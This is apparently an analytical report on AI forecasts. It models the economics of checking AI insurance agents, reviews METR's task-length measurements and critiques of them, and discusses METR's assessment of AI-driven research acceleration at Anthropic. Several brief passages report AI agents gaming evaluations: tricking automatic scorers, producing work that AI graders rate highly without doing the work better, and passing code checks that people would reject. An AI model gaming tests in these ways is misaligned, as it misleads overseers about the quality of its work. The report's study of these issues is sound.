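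| Who captures the revenue | AI Futures Project: Anthropic's revenue is growing 5–7 times a year | Kharazian: a price war erodes the labs' profits | Anthropic's break-even target: end of 2028 | The labs' revenue and profit, if they disclose them |
| Pilot projects | Amodei: companies move from assistance to automation | Narayanan and Kapoor: each organisation has to learn and reorganise | Amodei: about mid-2027. Pragmatists: no date | Share of pilots in daily use, and staff hours per case before and after |

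### Twenty steps in a row

Insurance claims illustrate the capability-reliability gap. An agent settling a claim might have to take 20 steps, such as reading the policy, comparing dates, looking at photographs and calculating the payment. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the claim, it completes 0.99^20, or about 82%, of claims correctly. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 98% correctly.

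The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs them. An agent will complete more claims than the formula predicts if it corrects its own errors or if its mistakes cluster in a few difficult claims.

If the agent cannot tell which 18 claims out of 100 it has spoiled, someone has to check all 100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person handles a claim for $40, while the agent costs $2 to run and $12 to check. An error that nobody catches costs $500 in wrong payments and complaints. To keep things simple, people make no errors, and the checker catches every spoiled claim and has a person redo it for $40. The cost per claim is then:

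with checking: 2 + 12 + 40 × share of claims spoiled

without checking: 2 + 500 × share of claims spoiled

| Success per step | Claims completed correctly | Cost if people check every claim | Cost if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | $40 | $323 |
| 99% | 82% | $21 | $93 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $15 | $12 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | $14 | $3 |

Even the 99% agent cuts the cost almost in half, so automation can save money long before an agent is reliable enough to work unchecked. But this is true only if checking is cheap. If the checker had to reread the whole file at a cost of $31, the 99% agent would save nothing.

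Programming has plenty of work that is easy to check, and AI can now often do very large tasks of this kind, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Easy checking also helps the labs train AI because, as the consultancy BCG explains, rewarding correct answers in training works best where people can check them easily and reliably.

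Once agents get about 99.87% of steps right, it becomes cheaper to stop checking their work. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% saves less than a dollar per claim for a company that still checks everything, but about $9 for one that does not. If the believers are right about how fast agents will improve, companies will soon have a strong incentive to remove the checker.

That incentive depends on the cost of a mistake. If an undetected error costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 99.99% per step. An agent that misreads a clause may also repeat the error in every claim under that policy before anyone notices, whereas a person's misreading affects only the files they handle.

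Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every action usually wastes most of the benefit or turns the person into a rubber stamp. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and agents that pass uncertain cases to people. If the 99.9% agent flags a fifth of claims as uncertain, including three quarters of those it got wrong, then checking only the flagged claims lowers the cost to about $7.50, which is less than the cost of checking every claim or none. At 99.99%, though, the same arrangement costs about $4.70, compared with $3 for no checking.

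They also predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A few companies in one industry are weak evidence for a general rule, but the comparison is relevant to insurers, who also need a licence to operate.

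### One claims department, two plans

A hypothetical insurer handles 100,000 household claims a year at these costs, so its claims department spends $4 million. The AI agents it can buy today get 99% of steps right.

A pragmatist would advise an insurer to buy AI agents now for simple claims, such as those for stolen bicycles, and to have people check the results. The pragmatist would also advise it to redesign the process so that agents prepare these claims from start to finish and people handle disputes, injuries and anything unusual, and to postpone job cuts that depend on agents working unsupervised.

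Believers have written less for claims managers, but their forecasts suggest they would advise the insurer to buy access to the best models on short contracts and test each new model on old claims whose correct outcome is already known. They would probably also advise it to redesign the process so that it can remove human checks from one type of claim at a time, and to postpone long commitments, such as a ten-year outsourcing contract or expensive software built around the weaknesses of today's models.

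These plans overlap a great deal in the first year. Shashwat Goenka, vice chairman of the Indian conglomerate RPSG Group, heard Altman predict early superintelligence in about two years and felt it was more like a deadline. Yet in *India's AI story has moved past adoption. Now comes the hard part* (2026), he recommends steps that a pragmatist could also recommend: redesigning workflows, deciding which decisions people should stop making repeatedly, and holding people accountable for how the system works.

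Advisory firms mostly tell companies to plan for the pragmatists' future, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. BCG, which sells help with organisational change, argues that no company can prepare for AI that matches the best people at everything. It recommends preparing for a "jagged frontier", where AI remains very good at some tasks and poor at others. Its reasoning is a version of Pascal's wager, in which a company that can do nothing useful about one future should prepare for the other. This ignores the futures in between. In one of the three scenarios that Nolan describes from Anthropic's research, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, and an insurer could prepare for that.

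Forrester's *The Real AI Bottleneck Is Organizational Reinvention, Not Computing Power* tells companies that AGI timelines do not matter for their 2026–2027 strategy and that they should start with processes they can control. Forrester sells research and advice on this kind of change. Its advice is reasonable for software the insurer can cancel next year, but the value of a ten-year contract signed in 2027 depends on what AI will do in the 2030s. Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* lists five attitudes to AGI, from "imminent" to "impossible", and mostly recommends watching for signs that each is correct. It still gives 2025 as Altman's date for AGI. Gartner also sells research and advice.

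If the insurer follows the believers' forecast too eagerly and dismisses its checkers, but the agents stay at 99% per step, it pays $93 per claim instead of $21. The extra $7.2 million a year is nearly twice the department's original budget. The insurer would avoid this if it followed the believers' own advice to test each model, and did so before letting people go.

If the company follows the pragmatists and the agents reach 99.99%, checking every claim costs about $1.1 million a year more than checking none, and the company might also lose customers to rivals that settle claims in minutes. Too much trust costs more than too much caution in this example because an undetected error costs $500. For sorting incoming mail, where a mistake might cost a few dollars, too much caution would cost more.

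The insurer also has to decide how many people to keep. In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In his view, companies can then either do the same work with fewer resources or do more with what they have (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). An insurer has limited room to do more, because its customers don't suffer more damage when claims become cheaper to handle. It could investigate fraud more thoroughly or answer customers faster, but it would hardly need ten times as much of either. Claims departments may therefore shrink even if AI creates plenty of work elsewhere.

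A company that cuts trainees first loses the future experts who would check its agents. The recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry warns, in a report covered by Arabian Business, that companies replacing entry-level staff are losing their future managers. Osmani's *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* describes the same danger for programmers, where a shortage of leaders would follow five to ten years later. Five trainees at $50,000 each would cost the insurer $250,000 a year. It will have wasted a few years of those salaries if the believers are right, but it will have people who know how to settle a claim if agents still need supervision in 2032.

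## Test scores and task lengths: what model evaluations show

Predictions about whole office jobs depend on how large a task AI can finish and how often it succeeds. METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, publishes the most widely cited measurements of both. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, for helping to test their models.

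### Measuring tasks in human hours

Models soon get nearly every question right on most AI tests, which researchers call saturation, and the harder tests that replace them use different scales. High scores can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models beat people at one test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put easy and hard tests on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for each task.

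METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how people are timed on these tasks. METR hires people with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

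An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the job, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

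A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could make good use of such an agent if it knew in advance which tasks were in each group.

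*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series up to February 2026. The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats these figures from The Information.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
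|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures from January 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November update again puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the slowdown has not yet appeared. The result depends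 on the dates chosen, though, and from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizons in the table double about every 4.7 months.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted the estimate is very noisy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the long ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used for Mythos Preview.

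Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Even so, GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. The November suite adds much longer tasks, which should help METR find the limits of the newest models. But most of the suite's human completion times are estimates, so "about a working week" is only a rough indication.

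Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that even the measured times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times matter, and published the code, nearly all of it written by AI. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting other sources of error.

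The trend changed much less. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor lengthens all the horizons by the same factor too. The original method also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. In that respect, METR's figures may understate what AI can do.

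ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger or weaker people. If stronger people did them, METR's times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than the chart suggests. If weaker people did them, the true growth would be slower. METR would have to release more data to settle this. Until then, Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust any single horizon, though it does little to undermine the trend.

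### Half the time is a low bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart does not address reliability at all, because it is based on a 50% success rate. He also thinks people exaggerated when they wrote that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, since there is plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at success rates of 80% or 95%.

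METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes on the older suite (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam.

Two points determine the curve, which can then be extended to higher success rates. The first two rows below are measurements, and the last two are extrapolations that METR has not tested. The Mythos Preview column uses 16 hours as the 50% horizon.

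| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 16 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 10 minutes |

In the insurance example, the company saved money by dropping its checks once agents completed about 97% of claims correctly. On this curve, Mythos Preview would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Most household claims probably take longer, and they differ from METR's tasks in other ways.

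METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. In response to the complaint about the low bar, it notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, employers who need higher reliability would wait longer for models to handle tasks of a given length, but the models would still reach that point. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the factor of four between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons equals about seven months of progress, and the factor of 99 between 50% and 99% equals about two years. Marcus is right that nobody has data for the top of that range, and the extrapolation is least reliable at the high success rates companies need.

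Marcus also argues that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than larger models. The source of the improvement hardly matters to a company buying an agent, but it matters more to someone who expects the curve to continue simply because labs will train bigger models.

### Tests with an answer key

Both critics also object to the choice of tasks. Witkin draws his list of problems largely from METR's own paper. A computer has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Marcus adds that success at 16-hour software tasks does not mean AI can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

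In an earlier article, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus called human working time a flawed measure of difficulty. One of METR's problems, matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. A task may take that long because it is conceptually hard or because it has many tedious details, and the two may not be equally difficult for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original paper, reports, however, that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out single steps. Human time therefore works as a summary measure of difficulty for this set of tasks, even if it does not explain what makes each one hard.

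METR accepts most of the criticism about realism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. It has also tested AI in other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AI that can complete programming tasks that take a person a working week could therefore be limited to tasks that take minutes in some other occupation.

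The broader Epoch Capabilities Index is a partial check because it does not depend on METR's timings. Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, gives both figures. Naam says about five points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, the two rates imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. But the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested, so the agreement shows consistency, not independent proof.

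A broad index can rise because of progress in only a few fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but had too little older data to rule one out. The labs have targeted programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

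The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpoge found with Claude is the most striking example of checkable work. The problem had been open since 1859. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every logical step, so a hidden error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Zvi treats the hypothesis as proved, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions.

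METR's method could not place this result on its scale because no person had ever finished the task. The result makes it much harder to argue that AI succeeds only at artificial exercises. People can trust a Lean proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which is rarely true of a business plan or a medical opinion.

### Judgement and paid work

METR's November update includes some tasks without an answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the weak results did not surprise him. But the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation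 design in about a year, so their judgement seems to be improving too.

Users report a similar weakness. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. These are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that if a benchmark relies on AI to grade open-ended work, a model could raise its score without doing the work any better.

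Other evaluators have tried to test models on tasks closer to paid work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology. The best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields in which they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars and rejected weighting industries by their share of the economy, so the benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

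The firm designed the test to be difficult for the best models, so a low first score was almost guaranteed. The 12% score does not mean that AI can do 12% of the work in these fields. How fast the score rises will be more informative, especially if it rises more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

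The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimate to calculate how long a person takes to achieve a further 1% improvement. The result was about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that fail, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

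At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 spent on people would produce an improvement of about 4%. Even the best of these agents therefore fell well short of people on a task that a computer can check and that bears directly on AI research. But the human figure is very uncertain, and newer models have since appeared. Further improvements were also hard to find, because volunteers had already found dozens. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original.

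### From benchmark hours to working hours

Both camps signed the prediction that AI would match experts on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so neither has to change its mind when AI reaches expert level on another one. They disagree about how well the ability to complete an hour-long benchmark task carries over to real work.

Part of the difference comes from context. The people whose times METR records know as little about a project as a new employee would. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes METR's testers a 40-hour week might take an insider only four hours. That roughly fits the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports a 46% success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

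If the discount stays at tenfold, it matters little to the believers' forecast, because horizons that grow tenfold a year make up for it in one year. The same is true of any other fixed penalty, including the substantial drop METR found when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

The pragmatists' case depends on the discount growing, or being so large for some kinds of work that progress on benchmarks barely affects them. Naam argues that the gap at 80% success is already far more than tenfold and widening. Tests of judgement should eventually show whether it is widening, but METR has only a few so far, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

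## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies can compare benchmarks with real work more directly than outside testers, because their staff use AI all day and they know how fast their models improve. Two analyses of such data appeared in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Naam, using figures from OpenAI and Google, concluded that AI is reliable only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes or less.

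### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Zvi, who quotes it at length, METR saw scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

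METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Zvi concedes that someone who looked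 only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise did not change.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other labs. One likely reason for the drop is that Anthropic used to be behind. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the leaders without any change in how research works, and Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in public data. METR also lists an unusually slow start, from 2023 to 2025, among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024 shows no doubling for the field as a whole, although it excludes anything the labs have not released.

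The estimate could also be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months, and METR has seen signs that the index sometimes understates how fast the models' real-world effects grow. But the index consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which neither a program nor a language model can easily grade. They also mention disagreements within METR's team.

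### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to build a model, does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but it did not start growing faster, and steady growth would have produced steady progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

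The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the acceleration differently. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This does not directly contradict METR, because a lab pays for experiments, data, staff and the computing power that runs its AI agents as well as training compute.

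Money spent on running agents fits both explanations, because an economist can count it as an input, like salaries, while METR can count the agents' work as AI assistance. Whether the acceleration can continue matters more than the label. If each further gain requires Anthropic to spend much more on agents, progress will depend on its revenue and on investors. If better agents do more research for the same money, the acceleration could partly sustain itself, as in the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The public evidence does not show which of these is happening.

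Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported roughly half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

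In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain for the company. In the bottleneck formula, if AI makes 46% of the research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole runs about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did that 46% instantly, the figure would rise only to about 1.9, so further acceleration would have to come mainly from the other 54%.

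Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, but others at METR disagree.

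In a simple version of this reasoning, the result depends heavily on the quality of the code. If coding accounts for a third of research and output follows a standard economic formula, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, or 2. If the new code uses twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output is multiplied by about 1.6. Kwa's result also describes one researcher's output, and the lab's overall pace will rise by less if people have to wait for experiments.

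### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The share that METR attributes to AI applies only to the extra speed. With progress at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Other estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share give different results:

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes all of it |
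|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic would reach if AI doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period. METR's central estimates put Anthropic slightly below that threshold. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace to meet the threshold, and that figure is well within the confidence interval.

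Based on her own reading of the report and the policy, METR's Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. The average since October 2025 does not rule this out, because METR found that AI's contribution grew over the year, so the current AI-driven pace could be higher than the average. But a recent rise might not count as sustained, and nobody can tell how long it will last.

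METR also looked at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic described AI's effect on its research differently in public and in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same risk report, which METR was able to read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.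 KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was to that threshold. For the wider debate, the size of the speedup matters more than whether it has reached a factor of 2. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

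### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, and METR could disclose both this and the fact that Anthropic had made redactions. Even the researchers who saw the material found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

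Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

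A misreading of complicated data seems more likely than deliberate exaggeration. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but the company had played down the acceleration in its August report, and METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a misreading.

The redactions weaken METR's forecast more than its estimate of past progress. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is important evidence against the pragmatists' expectation that bottlenecks will slow the loop. But Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view.

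### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents do at work. According to Naam, OpenAI's September post gave monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths, and a November update added later months and revised the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. He puts the figure for Google at nine minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools failed. He says uncertainty about this adjustment has little effect on his main conclusions.

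He compares these times with the METR time horizons predicted for the newest models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold.

Naam's comparison is useful because AI research is the work that matters most to the believers' forecast. But he estimated the predicted horizons using his own rule for converting index scores. METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, about four hours, is only 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is older than the models in Naam's comparison, so the present gap is probably wider, but nobody has measured it directly.

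The gap also looks smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI reported in September that agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's newest 50% horizon is about a working week, roughly 13 times as long as a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and models, but it suggests that agents inside OpenAI can do many long tasks and still fail at a fair number of short ones. Unclear instructions and missing context could cause such failures in tasks of any length.

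Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If the length of real research tasks that AI can do reliably doubles every four months, OpenAI's agents would close the gap in about 20 months and reach nine hours by mid-2028. Benchmark horizons would also have grown by then, but agents that could reliably do nine-hour tasks at work would be valuable whatever their test scores.

The calculation assumes that AI's performance on real work improves as fast as its performance on benchmarks. The table shows what happens if it improves more slowly, starting in October 2026 from Naam's figure of 16 minutes.

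| Doubling time in real work | 80% success on nine-hour tasks | 80% success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2028 | March 2029 |
| 8 months | February 2030 | August 2031 |
| 12 months | late 2031 | early 2034 |

If the length of tasks agents can handle doubled every eight months at work and every four months in tests, the gap between the two would grow from 33-fold to more than 1,000-fold by the time agents could handle nine-hour tasks at work. Benchmarks would then be a very poor guide to employment in an ordinary office.

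Naam thinks something like this is already happening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. This is the strongest part of his argument, since a widening gap would undermine the believers' forecast. But the data cover only four months at one company, and people tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. If a researcher now gives an agent a confusing 30-minute task that nobody would have given it in June, the recorded success rate could stay flat while the agent becomes much more useful.

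Part of the gap exists because AI-written work often passes tests even when people would reject it. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test.

### Agents as research leaders

Anthropic measures autonomy with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

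Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures gives a similar result, about 93% in December 2027. Six months of growth is little evidence for such a forecast, and the remaining work is likely to be the hardest to automate. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so the index may partly reflect Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

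Staff interviewed by METR gave a more modest account. They said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This is consistent with the index, because an agent can lead a well-defined project while a person chooses the project, corrects the work and decides whether the result is worth using.

Models also seem to be getting better at replacing researchers, though progress on Anthropic's test of this has not been steady. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the test, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, but the later Mythos 5 scored only 50.3%.

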